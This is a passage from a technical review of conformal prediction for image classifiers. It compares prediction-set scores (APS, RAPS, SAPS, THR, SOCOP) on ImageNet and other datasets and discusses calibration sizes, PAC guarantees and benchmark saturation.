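| fox squirrel | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| marmot | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| weasel | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| hare | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
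| 5th label | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.9001 | 1.2001 | 0.95 |
| 100th label | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.9096 | 10.71 | 10.45 |

Each method has its own threshold, so scores can't be compared across columns. The relevant measure is how quickly scores rise down a column.

### How tiny probabilities make long sets

The APS scores in the table hardly rise after the fourth label, because each remaining label adds only 0.0001 to the total. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore increases the squirrel photograph's set from four labels to 502. RAPS would need a threshold above 10 to include 100 labels.

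An APS threshold can easily end up in this range. For some calibration images, the recorded label is deep in the tail, among hundreds of labels with tiny softmax outputs. The difference between an output of 0.0001 and one of 0.0002 is mostly noise, so the label's rank is close to random. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if 5% of the recorded labels rank this low, APS has to choose large sets at a 95% target. Every other image with a similar tail then gets a large set too.

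Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the probabilities out of APS altogether and using only a label's rank as its score. For the Inception network on ImageNet, the average set size at 90% coverage fell from 88.18 to 6.33. Without probabilities, every image gets a list of the same length, give or take one label, and the average length follows from the network's accuracy alone. If the recorded label is among the top two for 88% of images and among the top three for 93%, a 90% target needs

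2 + (0.90 − 0.88) / (0.93 − 0.88) = 2.4 labels.

In other words, 60% of the images get two labels and 40% get three, chosen at random.

A list of fixed length doesn't show the user which images are hard. SAPS restores some of that information by keeping the top softmax output. With λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 1.0, the squirrel photograph would get five labels, while a photograph with a top output of 0.97 would get one. Across twelve ImageNet classifiers, Huang and colleagues report average set sizes at 90% coverage of 20.95 for APS, 3.29 for RAPS and 2.98 for SAPS. At 95% coverage, the sizes were 44.67, 8.57 and 7.55. Most of the reduction comes from dealing with the tail, and the choice between RAPS and SAPS matters much less.

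### Nine networks on ImageNet

In the best-known comparison, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested nine pretrained networks on the ImageNet validation set. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20,000 calibration images and 20,000 test images at random. They chose the RAPS penalty using separate tuning images. The table gives average set sizes at 90% coverage for five of the networks. The "fixed length" column is for lists that switch randomly between two neighbouring lengths to reach exactly 90% coverage. The THR figures come from a second run of the same experiment.

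| Network | Top-1 accuracy | APS | Fixed length | RAPS | THR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt101 | 79.3% | 19.7 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| ResNet152 | 78.3% | 10.4 | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.76 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 12.3 | 3.14 | 2.57 | 2.05 |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 16.2 | 5.72 | 4.43 | 3.64 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 89.1 | 6.30 | 5.32 | 4.06 |

All these methods had coverage within about 0.1 percentage points of the target. More accurate networks didn't always have smaller APS sets. ResNeXt101 is the most accurate of the nine networks, but its APS sets were almost twice as large as those of ResNet152. Adding up softmax outputs to 0.90 without calibration gave lower coverage. For ResNeXt101, it covered only 88.9%, with 17.1 labels per set on average.

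RAPS produces sets about a tenth the size of those from APS, but APS is a weak baseline here. A list of fixed length is a fairer one, because it requires only the network's ranking of the labels, not their probabilities. RAPS sets were 16% to 25% smaller than the fixed-length lists, depending on the network. At a 95% target, the ResNeXt101 averages were 46.3 labels for APS, 5.64 for the fixed length and 4.21 for RAPS.

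Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved that RAPS can always match the fixed length. Let k* be the shortest fixed length that reaches the target on the calibration set. If λ = 1 and k_reg is at most k*, no RAPS set contains a label outside the top k*, because running totals of softmax outputs never exceed 1 and a penalty of 1 per rank outweighs any difference between them. In practice, a lighter penalty did just as well. With ResNet152 and k_reg = 1, the average size was 11.2 labels without a penalty, 3.6 with λ = 0.01, 2.1 with λ = 0.2 and 2.2 with λ = 1. A poor choice of k_reg did more harm. With k_reg = 50, the average never fell below 6.9 labels. About 1,000 tuning images were enough to avoid a poor choice.

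THR, the simplest score, gave the smallest sets. Its sets had 15% to 23% fewer labels than those from RAPS on all nine networks, even though the softmax outputs are not true probabilities. This is partly because THR leaves out the recorded label on some hard images, where including it would take many labels. RAPS also does this, but to a lesser degree. A user who cares only about average set size has little reason to use a more elaborate score.

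### Why published sizes disagree

Reported set sizes for the same method and network architecture can differ severalfold. One cause is temperature scaling, which Dabah and Tirer applied before three conformal methods. For ResNet152 on ImageNet, the best temperature was 1.227. At 90% coverage, it increased the average APS set from 6.34 labels to 11.1 and the average RAPS set from 2.71 to 4.30, while the average THR set barely changed, from 1.95 to 1.92. A temperature above 1 moves probability from the top labels into the tail, so APS has to include many low-probability labels to recover it.

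Making the confidence scores more accurate can make the prediction sets longer. Dabah and Tirer found that coverage within individual classes improved at the same time. They suggest choosing the temperature to balance short sets against coverage within classes, and using a separate temperature for the confidence shown to the user. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also found longer APS and RAPS sets after temperature scaling, but stresses that the effect depends on whether the temperature flattens or sharpens the softmax outputs. For an underconfident network, such as the ConvNeXt model that Hekler and colleagues tested, temperature scaling sharpens the outputs and should make APS sets shorter.

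How the network was trained probably matters too. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) report that APS averaged 1.60 labels at 90% coverage with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Angelopoulos and colleagues had 12.3. Temperature alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because 1.60 is less than even THR needed in the older experiment. The two networks have the same design but presumably different trained weights. In the newer test, APS even gave slightly smaller sets than RAPS, which averaged 1.77.

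The large advantage of RAPS over APS has therefore been shown only for particular networks at particular temperatures. Set sizes can be compared only within one experiment, where every method gets the same softmax outputs and the same target. Boman suggests also averaging the set size over targets from an error rate of 0.1% to the network's own top-1 error rate, so that the result does not depend on a single choice of α.

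### Shorter sets from the same network

Several recent methods improve the inputs to the score without changing the conformal step. Test-time augmentation runs the network on altered copies of a photograph, such as flipped, cropped or shifted ones, and combines the outputs. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) used 12 kinds of alteration and learned a weight for each. They learned the weights on a separate fifth of the labelled images so that the rest could still serve as a valid calibration set.

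Combining a ResNet-50's predictions on several altered copies of each ImageNet photograph shrank the average RAPS set from 5.64 labels to 4.89 at a 95% target, and from 37.8 to 31.2 at 99%. Such gains are possible because the network's rankings are unstable. At a 99% target, flipping each photograph left to right changed the size of the set for 75% of them. Combining copies averages out some of this noise and can lift the recorded label from, say, 200th place to 100th. That doesn't improve top-1 accuracy, but it lowers the threshold, which removes wrong labels from other sets.

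Each altered copy requires another run of the network, but a few copies give most of the benefit. Averaging equally over the original, one random crop and one flip gave a mean of 4.91 labels per set at the 95% target, practically the same as the 12 weighted alterations, and it needs no labelled images to learn weights. On photographs of 200 bird species, the learned weights reduced the mean set size only from 3.62 to 3.57, well within the variation between trials.

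Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, leaves the softmax outputs unchanged. The overall level tends to be high for images like those in the training data and low for unfamiliar ones. In one pair of CIFAR-100 images, the top softmax outputs were 1.0 and 0.998, but the overall levels measured 32.5 and 14.1. The network classified the first image correctly but ranked the recorded label of the second 27th.

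The method multiplies an image's scores by a weight that grows with this level. Scores rise for familiar images, so fewer labels stay below the threshold, while unfamiliar images keep more labels. The weighted result is still a score, so the coverage proof applies unchanged. On ImageNet at 95% coverage, the average set size fell from 4.22 to 3.88 for RAPS and from 3.99 to 3.84 for APS, but barely changed for SAPS (3.67 to 3.66). The gains were larger at 99%, where the average for RAPS fell from 37.0 labels to 31.5. At 90% there was no consistent gain.

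### Average size or a single label

Even a set of two labels leaves someone to choose between them, and the average set size can obscure how often this happens. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2026) reports results for an EfficientNet model at 95% coverage. RAPS sets averaged 1.91 labels, and 77% of the images got more than one label. THR sets averaged 1.54 labels, and 33% of the images got more than one.

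Wang and colleagues designed a score, SOCOP, that aims for single labels directly. It starts from the goal of minimising

(share of images with more than one label) + λ × (average set size)

while keeping the coverage at the target. For a single image, this means that every label costs λ and that the second label costs an extra 1. In return, each label contributes its probability. A label's score is the lowest price per unit of probability at which the best set for that image would include it.

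For the squirrel photograph with λ = 0.2, "fox squirrel" adds a penalty of 0.2 and a probability of 0.55, or about 0.36 of penalty per unit of probability. Adding "marmot" brings a further penalty of 1.2 for a probability of 0.20, a ratio of 6.0. Adding "marmot" and "weasel" together brings 1.4 for 0.30, a ratio of 4.7, and including "hare" as well brings 1.6 for 0.35, a ratio of 4.6. Adding all three together gives the lowest ratio because the extra penalty applies only once. The three labels therefore get the same score, and the set grows directly from one label to four.

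When λ is very large, the extra penalty for a second label becomes negligible and SOCOP turns into THR. When λ = 0, labels after the second add no penalty, so an image gets either one label or all 1,000. This extreme is selective classification, because listing every label amounts to declining to answer. With a retrained ResNet152, it gave a single label to 75% of the ImageNet images. Errors can occur only among those images, so about 7% of them were wrong, although coverage over all images was 95%.

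Wang and colleagues used 10,000 images to find a useful value between the extremes, another 20,000 for calibration and 20,000 for testing. The table shows their averages over 100 random splits of the ImageNet validation set, at 95% coverage. Each cell gives the average set size, followed by the share of images whose set has more than one label.

| Network | RAPS | THR | SOCOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 (retrained) | 3.16 / 60% | 2.27 / 47% | 2.48 / 37% |
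| ConvNeXt-base | 2.55 / 84% | 1.90 / 40% | 2.09 / 32% |
| Swin-v2-b | 2.31 / 48% | 1.88 / 40% | 2.07 / 32% |
| EfficientNet-v2-l | 1.91 / 77% | 1.54 / 33% | 1.66 / 26% |
| ViT-h-14 | 1.38 / 31% | 1.29 / 22% | 1.36 / 18% |

SOCOP beat RAPS on both measures for every network, but RAPS was tuned only for average size. Compared with THR, SOCOP did better on one measure and worse on the other. On ResNet152, it gave several labels to about a fifth fewer images, but its average set was 9% larger. The figures imply that images with several labels got 5.0 on average under SOCOP and 3.7 under THR. Part of that increase arises because SOCOP gives mildly ambiguous images a single label, which removes them from this average.

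The better method depends on how the longer sets are used. If a person reviews every set with more than one label, and a list of five takes little longer than a list of three, SOCOP saves a fifth of the reviews. If the time grows with each label, THR is better. The user can also adjust the balance between set size and the number of reviews by changing λ. For the same ResNet152, λ = 0.01 left 28% of images with more than one label and gave an average set size of 5.08, while λ = 1 gave 42% and 2.35. SOCOP also works with a different limit, so an operator who can handle two labels but not three could minimise the share of images with more than two.

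The difference between the two measures also appears when the sets come from full conformal prediction. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, tested this method with CLIP, a network that matches images to text descriptions and can be adapted to new labels with few examples. Their split version uses half the labelled images to adapt CLIP and half to set the threshold. The full version uses all the images for both steps, but it must refit the classifier for each label a new image might have, to keep that image exchangeable with the others. They estimated that this refitting would take about 500 seconds per ImageNet photograph with ordinary training.

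Two shortcuts reduced the time to about 0.03 seconds. The first is an ordinary conformal step, based on CLIP's original outputs, that discards unlikely labels with a permitted error rate of 0.5%. The full method then tests only the remaining labels, with a permitted error rate of 4.5%, so by the union bound the two steps together miss the recorded label at most 5% of the time. The second shortcut is a formula that updates the classifier for each candidate label instead of refitting it.

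Across 11 image collections at a 95% target, sets from the split version averaged 3.3 labels, and 51.9% of images got a single label. Full conformal prediction with the updating formula but without the discarding step had the same average, but 57.4% of images got a single label. With the discarding step added, the average was 3.5 labels and 56.0% of images got a single label. The full versions gave smaller sets to most images and larger ones to the hardest, a difference that can't be seen from the average alone.

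The updating formula only approximates a proper refit, and Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that the coverage theorem does not hold when they use it. Measured coverage averaged 95.6%, and exact versions gave nearly the same results, but a user who needs a proof would have to use the slower exact computation or return to the split method.

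## How much held-out data does a tight guarantee need?

Several of the set sizes above come from experiments with 20,000 calibration images. A clinic with photographs of a rare skin condition might have 100. Split conformal prediction guarantees average coverage in both cases, but the clinic's own calibration set is much more likely to give coverage far from the target.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

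For each calibration image, consider the share of all future images that would have a lower score than it does. If the images are i.i.d. and no scores tie, these shares are n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. That is true for any network and any scoring rule. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so its coverage is the k-th smallest of these n numbers, which follows a known distribution:

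coverage from one calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage derived earlier. The standard deviation is about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), so halving the spread takes four times as many images. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that if scores tie, the coverage can only be higher than this law implies. The table applies the law to a 90% target.

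| Calibration images | Misses allowed | Range of coverage for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 84.8% to 94.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 88.4% to 91.5% | 48% |
| 20,000 | 1,999 | 89.65% to 90.35% | 50% |

A "miss" is a calibration image whose prediction set would leave out its recorded label. About one in 18 calibration sets of 100 images gives coverage below 85%. With 19 images, as in the earlier worked example, about one in 12 gives coverage below 80%.

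More data makes the shortfalls in coverage smaller, but nearly half of all calibration sets still give coverage below the target at every size. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration images, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. A user can calculate the number needed for a particular tolerance, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) does for a range of cases. Keeping coverage within one percentage point of a 90% target for 90% of calibration sets takes about 2,400 images, and keeping it within half a point takes about 9,700.

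### Allowing for an unlucky calibration set

A user who needs the coverage to hold for the calibration set in hand can choose a more cautious threshold. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, worked out such a rule for neural networks. (The same lead author later developed the accuracy intervals described above.) It uses the THR score, so a set contains every label whose softmax output reaches a common cut-off. The user picks a permitted error rate ε and a failure probability δ, and the method finds the largest number of misses k for which

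Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n − i) < δ.

It then sorts the calibration images by the softmax output for their recorded label, from lowest to highest, and places the cut-off at image k + 1, so exactly k images fall below it.

The proof uses the cut-off at which the true error rate is exactly ε. The chosen cut-off has a higher error rate only if it is stricter than this one, which requires k or fewer calibration images to miss at the ε cut-off. Each image misses there with probability ε, independently of the others, so the sum above gives the chance of k or fewer misses. Because stricter cut-offs always give smaller sets, this single calculation covers all possible cut-offs, and the proof needs no union bound, unlike the threshold search of Geifman and El-Yaniv.

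The sum also equals the probability that coverage falls below 1 − ε under the Beta law, with k misses allowed. PAC prediction sets are therefore split conformal sets with a stricter target, and the law shows how much stricter. For a coverage of at least 90% with δ = 0.1, the rule allows 5 misses among 100 calibration images, 87 among 1,000 and 1,945 among 20,000. The resulting coverage averages 94.1%, 91.2% and 90.3%, respectively. The margin above 90%, which almost disappears with 20,000 images, protects against an unlucky calibration sample but makes the prediction sets larger.

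### A 1% error limit on ImageNet

Park and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet with a ResNet, 20,000 calibration images, a permitted error rate of 1% (ε = 0.01) and δ = 10⁻⁵. The binomial sum allows 142 misses, or 0.71% of the images. Split conformal prediction with a 99% target would allow 199.

The paper plots the smallest, median and largest set sizes but doesn't give the numbers. In the plots, sets are much larger for images the network misclassified than for those it got right. For scale, the later ResNet-50 experiments described above, which used a different score (RAPS), averaged about 37 labels per set at a 99% target. Temperature scaling, fitted on separate images, noticeably reduced the largest ResNet sets. It also gave smaller sets for AlexNet, an older network, but larger ones for GoogLeNet, so it is worth comparing results with and without scaling. More accurate networks had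 smaller sets, with sizes falling from AlexNet, which misclassified 47.8% of the test images, to GoogLeNet (29.4%) to ResNet (21.3%).

On the test images, the sets missed the recorded label 0.66% of the time with AlexNet and 0.61% with GoogLeNet. Both rates are consistent with the guarantee, but no single test could confirm a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. Park and colleagues also built sets by adding labels until their softmax outputs totaled 99%, without choosing a threshold on calibration images. With temperature scaling, the error rate of these sets came close to the 1% limit, but they were much larger than the sets with the guarantee.

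The permitted error rate affects the sets far more than the failure probability does. Relaxing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 0.1, a factor of 10,000, raises the allowed misses only from 142 to 181. Doubling ε to 2% raises them to about 318. The reason is that the gap between ε and the allowed miss rate is at most

√(2 ε ln(1/δ) / n),

in which δ appears only inside a logarithm. Changing ε, by contrast, moves the target itself, and each step towards 100% coverage requires the sets to include recorded labels that the network ranked very low. A user can therefore ask for a very small δ at little cost, if the calibration set is large.

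### Why the older bound fails

Statistical learning theory offers a more general way to bound the error, based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is. A single adjustable cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. For such a family, the bound used by Park and colleagues adds a margin to the observed miss rate of

√((ln(2n) + 1 + ln(4/δ)) / n).

With n = 20,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the margin is √(24.5/20,000) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Even with no misses on the calibration images, the bound would only guarantee an error rate of at most 3.5%, so it can't certify 1%. That would require about 271,000 images with no misses, more than five times the size of the ImageNet validation set, while the binomial rule needs about 1,150.

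Both calculations are valid and use the same cut-off and images. The VC margin is looser because it must hold for any family of rules with the same VC dimension and, like the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, is equally wide for rare and common errors.

This problem is harder for bounds that use only training images, mainly PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. Training has adjusted millions of weights to fit those images, so a low training error is weak evidence of a low true error, and the bound has to add a penalty for how much the weights could have memorized. Temperature scaling and the choice of a cut-off each fit only one number, which is why Park and colleagues could use learning theory for these steps but not for the network. Counting errors on held-out images requires no such penalty. With 20,000 held-out images, even the loose Hoeffding inequality limits the true error rate of any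 fixed network to 1.7 points above the observed one, with δ = 10⁻⁵, however many weights the network has.

### The smallest calibration set that can work

The best possible outcome is a calibration set without any misses. If the true error rate were ε, this would happen by chance with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To rule it out, the user needs (1 − ε)ⁿ < δ. Since (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most e^(−εn), it is enough to have

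n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

With fewer images than this minimum (apart from a small rounding difference), the binomial rule can guarantee only sets that contain every label. The table gives the minimum for three error rates, and its last column shows how many images a threshold based on Hoeffding's inequality would need. The Hoeffding figures for the 1% and 0.1% limits come from *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

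| Error limit | Binomial, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Binomial, δ = 0.05 | Hoeffding, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,150 | 300 | 15,178 |
| 0.1% | 11,500 | 3,000 | 1,499,866 |
| One in a million | 11.5 million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

Lowering the error limit tenfold requires ten times as many images with the binomial rule, but a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's inequality. A user with a strict limit who relies on Hoeffding's inequality could therefore wrongly conclude that a guarantee would need too many images.

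ImageNet has too few images to guarantee a limit of one error in a million with either formula. Its training and validation sets together contain about 1.33 million photographs, less than half of the 3 million required, and using them all for calibration would leave none to train the network. A better network would not lower this minimum, which depends only on ε and δ.

The minimum is also a poor goal in practice. If no misses are allowed, the worst calibration image sets the threshold. If one image is mislabeled and the network gives its recorded label a softmax output near zero, every future set may have to contain hundreds of labels. Extra images let the method ignore such cases. At ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, 300 calibration images allow no misses, 1,000 allow 4 (0.4%), and 20,000 allow 176 (0.88%), so the allowed share approaches the full 1% as the calibration set grows.

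### What the stricter guarantee costs in labels

Long and colleagues compared the average and PAC guarantees on ImageNet, using a ResNet-152 with the THR score. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 1,000 validation images at random for calibration and tested on the other 49,000. The target was 90% coverage with δ = 0.1, so a method with a PAC guarantee should reach 90% coverage in at least 90% of the trials.

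| Method | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.1% | 54.7% | 1.8 |
| PAC, exact binomial | 91.2% | 90.4% | 2.0 |
| PAC, Bernstein | 92.7% | 99.6% | 2.4 |
| PAC, Hoeffding | 93.4% | 100% | 2.7 |
| DRO, radius 0.02 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 2.3 |
| DRO, radius 0.03 | 93.5% | 96.5% | 3.0, without vacuous trials |

Split conformal prediction met its guarantee, which applies to average coverage, but its coverage fell below 90% in almost half of the trials, close to what the Beta law predicts. The shortfalls were mostly small, since only one in 20 calibration sets of 1,000 images gives coverage below about 88.4%.

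Park and colleagues used the exact binomial rule, which gives a guarantee that applies to one's own calibration set and raised the average set size only from 1.8 to 2.0 labels. Bernstein's inequality is a simpler formula that, unlike Hoeffding's, accounts for the low variance of rare errors. For a user who asked for 90% reliability, the binomial rule delivered it with the smallest sets. Long and colleagues call the Bernstein and Hoeffding versions the sweet spot because they succeeded in essentially every trial, but that extra reliability comes from loose formulas, and a user who wants it can get it from the binomial rule by choosing a smaller δ.

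The last two rows use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a method from decision-making under uncertainty. It guards against every distribution of scores within a certain distance, the radius, of the calibration scores. For a single score per image, this means adding the radius to the ordinary threshold instead of raising the threshold's rank. The threshold is then finite for a calibration set of any size, but THR scores can't exceed 1, so a threshold above 1 lets in every label. This happened in 6% of the trials with a radius of 0.03, where every set contained all 1,000 labels. Including those trials raises the average set size from 3.0 to 63.1.

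Both radii also lacked a proof. Long and colleagues picked them as design choices because the certified radius depends on the unknown distribution of the scores. For 1,000 images and scores between 0 and 1, their formula gives a radius of at least 0.039, the value for perfectly evenly spread scores. A certified radius would therefore have raised the threshold further and produced more vacuous trials. On this benchmark, DRO gave longer sets and a weaker guarantee than the binomial rule, though it might still be useful for scores without an upper limit or for very small calibration sets.

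### Using the same images for fitting and calibration

Split conformal prediction can't use the calibration images to train the classifier. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) points out that this will probably make the fitted model less accurate, particularly when half of the data goes to calibration. Holding out 1,000 photographs hardly matters for a network trained on 1.3 million, but holding out images matters more when someone has only a few labelled ones per class and needs them to adapt an existing network to new labels.

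Full conformal prediction avoids this loss, but the tests by Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu don't show a clear saving in data. They drew 50 random samples of 16,000 labelled ImageNet images each. At a 95% target, their fast version, with both of the shortcuts described above, reached at least 94.5% coverage in every sample. The split version did so in 94% of the samples. The fast version also gave a single label to 27.9% of the images, compared with 20.1% for the split version, but its sets were larger on average, with 5.7 labels rather than 4.2.

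The step that discards unlikely labels probably explains much of the gain in reliability. Across all 11 image collections at the same target, coverage came within half a point of the target in 79.5% of samples for the split version, 80.5% for full conformal prediction without the discarding step, and 88.7% for full conformal prediction with it. The cautious union bound used in the discarding step raised average coverage from 95.2% to 95.6%. A split method with a slightly stricter target would also fall short less often.

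Results were worst with the fewest labelled images, four per class. With a 90% target, the fast version's coverage averaged 88.2% over ten collections, and 27% of samples came within half a percentage point of the target. Refitting the classifier from scratch for each candidate label gave 88.3%, so the approximate updating formula was not the main cause of the shortfall. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu left the explanation to future work.

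The results were more encouraging in a further test, which applied a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs with the same 1,000 labels, using eight labelled images per class. At a 95% target, the full version averaged 10.6 labels per set and the split version 11.7, with practically the same coverage.

### Generated calibration images

Another way to enlarge a small calibration set is to add artificial images. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, using 30 ImageNet classes with 15 real photographs of each. They wanted 95% coverage within every class, so each class needed its own threshold. At that level, split conformal prediction needs at least 19 real images per class to rule out any label, so with only 15 it returned all 30 labels every time.

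One study used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to make 1,000 calibration images per class. Treating these as real photographs would void the guarantee, because they are not exchangeable with the images the classifier will be used on. Thresholds set from generated images alone gave coverage of 56.7% for Siberian huskies and 0.6% for admiral butterflies.

The method therefore takes a threshold from the generated images and uses the real ones to limit it. With 15 real images, a 95% target and the experiment's settings, the final threshold is either the one from the generated images or the worst score among the real ones, whichever is higher. A new image scores no worse than the worst of 15 exchangeable ones with probability 15/16, so coverage is at least 93.75% however bad the generated images are. The average set size fell from 30 labels to between 2.9 and 7.4, depending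 on the class. Coverage was 94.1% for huskies and 93.6% for admirals, which is within sampling error of the guaranteed minimum.

The sets shrank from 30 labels mainly because the user accepted a guarantee of 93.75% instead of 95%, not because of the generated images. The paper also reports split conformal prediction with a 90% target, which uses no generated images and takes the worst of the 15 real scores as its threshold. It has the same guaranteed minimum coverage of 93.75% as the new method. Averaged over the 30 classes, its sets had 4.3 labels and 93.9% coverage, compared with 4.5 labels and 95.7% for the new method.

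Adding generated images brought coverage closer to 95% and, for some classes, reduced its variation between calibration sets. For the junco, a small bird that Stable Diffusion evidently generates well enough, coverage varied less than half as much as with real images alone, but for the husky it varied just as much.

The method in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose how much extra error, now written ε, to accept above the target error rate α. It keeps a label only if the label is in the ordinary set at error rate α and also in the set calibrated on real and generated images together, the ordinary set at the looser error rate α + ε, or both. The error rate can't exceed α + ε, whatever the quality of the generated images. In the paper's ImageNet test, with α = 5% and ε = 2%, coverage for magpies stayed close to 95%, while the looser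 threshold from real images alone gave coverage as low as 60% on some calibration sets.

The generated images in this test came from FLUX, another image generator. Its huskies looked convincing, but calibrating on them alone gave only about 60% coverage, so a user can't tell whether generated images will help by looking at them.

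## Which datasets, networks and error levels make a meaningful test?

Even with plenty of calibration images, a test can reveal little if the dataset is too easy for the network or the target coverage is too low. If the target is very high, the results may depend more on mistakes in the dataset's labels than on the method.

### What different image collections can show

Most studies use a few public datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes, contain tiny photographs, so experiments on them run quickly. ImageNet has many more classes, which leads to the long tails of tiny probabilities that can make APS sets large. Fine-grained datasets have classes that look alike, such as aircraft models or cat and dog breeds, and EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten classes. None of these datasets is medical, although papers on guarantees often cite medicine as a motivation.

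*Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* covers nine of the smaller collections. It uses CLIP for zero-shot classification, in which the model receives only the class names and no training on the collection itself. The table gives results for the most accurate of four CLIP versions, using the THR score, a 90% target and 1,000 calibration images. The last column shows the average set size divided by the number of classes.

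| Collection | Classes | Top-1 accuracy | Average set size | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 60.3% | 2.46 | 25% |
| Pets | 37 | 93.5% | 0.95 | 2.6% |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 53.4% | 9.91 | 21% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 32.5% | 7.40 | 7.4% |
| Food101 | 101 | 90.9% | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 101 | 75.1% | 1.94 | 1.9% |
| Flowers | 102 | 79.6% | 2.03 | 2.0% |
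| Cars | 196 | 76.9% | 1.57 | 0.8% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 67.7% | 2.92 | 0.7% |

The prediction sets for satellite images are smaller than those for scenes, but they include a quarter of all possible labels, compared with less than 1% for scenes. Accuracy doesn't reliably predict set size either. CLIP identifies the right aircraft far less often than the right texture, yet the aircraft sets are smaller. This is probably because CLIP mostly confuses an aircraft with a few similar ones, so the right label ranks near the top even when it isn't first.

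Stricter targets make these differences larger. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller CLIP network at 95% coverage. Its EuroSAT sets averaged 5.6 of the ten labels, so a user learns very little about a satellite image from them. The average was 11.3 labels for CIFAR-100 and 10.1 for ImageNet, even though ImageNet has ten times as many classes.

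### When a single label is enough

If a network's top-1 accuracy is above the target coverage, its best guess alone meets the target, so the test is saturated. At 90% coverage, no method can average fewer than 0.90 labels per set, because every set that contains the recorded label has at least one. A better score can therefore only lower the average set size from 1.00 towards 0.90 by producing empty sets, which are useless.

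For this reason, *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* leaves out Caltech101, a collection of object photographs on which most of the CLIP versions exceeded 90% accuracy. The version in the table also exceeded 90% on pets and food, where its sets averaged less than one label. On pets, a list of fixed length needed exactly one label in every trial. APS averaged 1.33 labels and RAPS 1.29, so the methods differed only in how many unnecessary labels they added.

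A nearly saturated test can also rank methods in the wrong order. Boman compared scores using a ResNet-50 that classified 96.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The set sizes, averaged over error rates below the network's own, ranged only from 1.08 labels for the best score to 1.35 for the worst. APS beat RAPS and SAPS on CIFAR-10 but had the largest sets of the three on ImageNet.

ImageNet itself is now close to saturation at a 90% target. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a top-1 accuracy of 89.3%, a record for linear probing, which trains only a new final layer. Networks whose other layers are also trained on ImageNet can do slightly better. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), a ranking updated in May 2026, lists CoCa first at 91.0%. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* dates that result to May 2022. With CoCa, one label per image would meet a 90% target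 but fall four points short of a 95% one.

The benefit of a new method can diminish well before that point. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write several descriptions of each ImageNet label and compared each photograph with all of them. Their score favours labels that rank near the top under every description. They tested eight vision-language models on ImageNet at a 95% target. For the least accurate model, which was right on 65.6% of images, the average set shrank from 19.6 labels to 13.0. For the most accurate, at 79.5%, it shrank only from 3.1 to 3.0, a difference much smaller than the variation between trials. Simply averaging that model's outputs over the descriptions also gave 3.0.

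Even the strongest of these eight models was more than ten points less accurate than CoCa. A paper that tests a new score only on weak networks can therefore report a large gain that users of a current network would not get.

### How much a better network helps

*Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) compared six networks on ImageNet at a 90% coverage target, using half of the validation images for calibration and averaging the results over ten random splits. The networks were two ResNets, two vision transformers (ViT) pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, and two "data-efficient" transformers (DeiT) trained only on the usual 1,000 classes.

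| Network | Top-1 accuracy | THR | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.05 | 9.06 | 3.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 1.79 | 6.37 | 2.98 |
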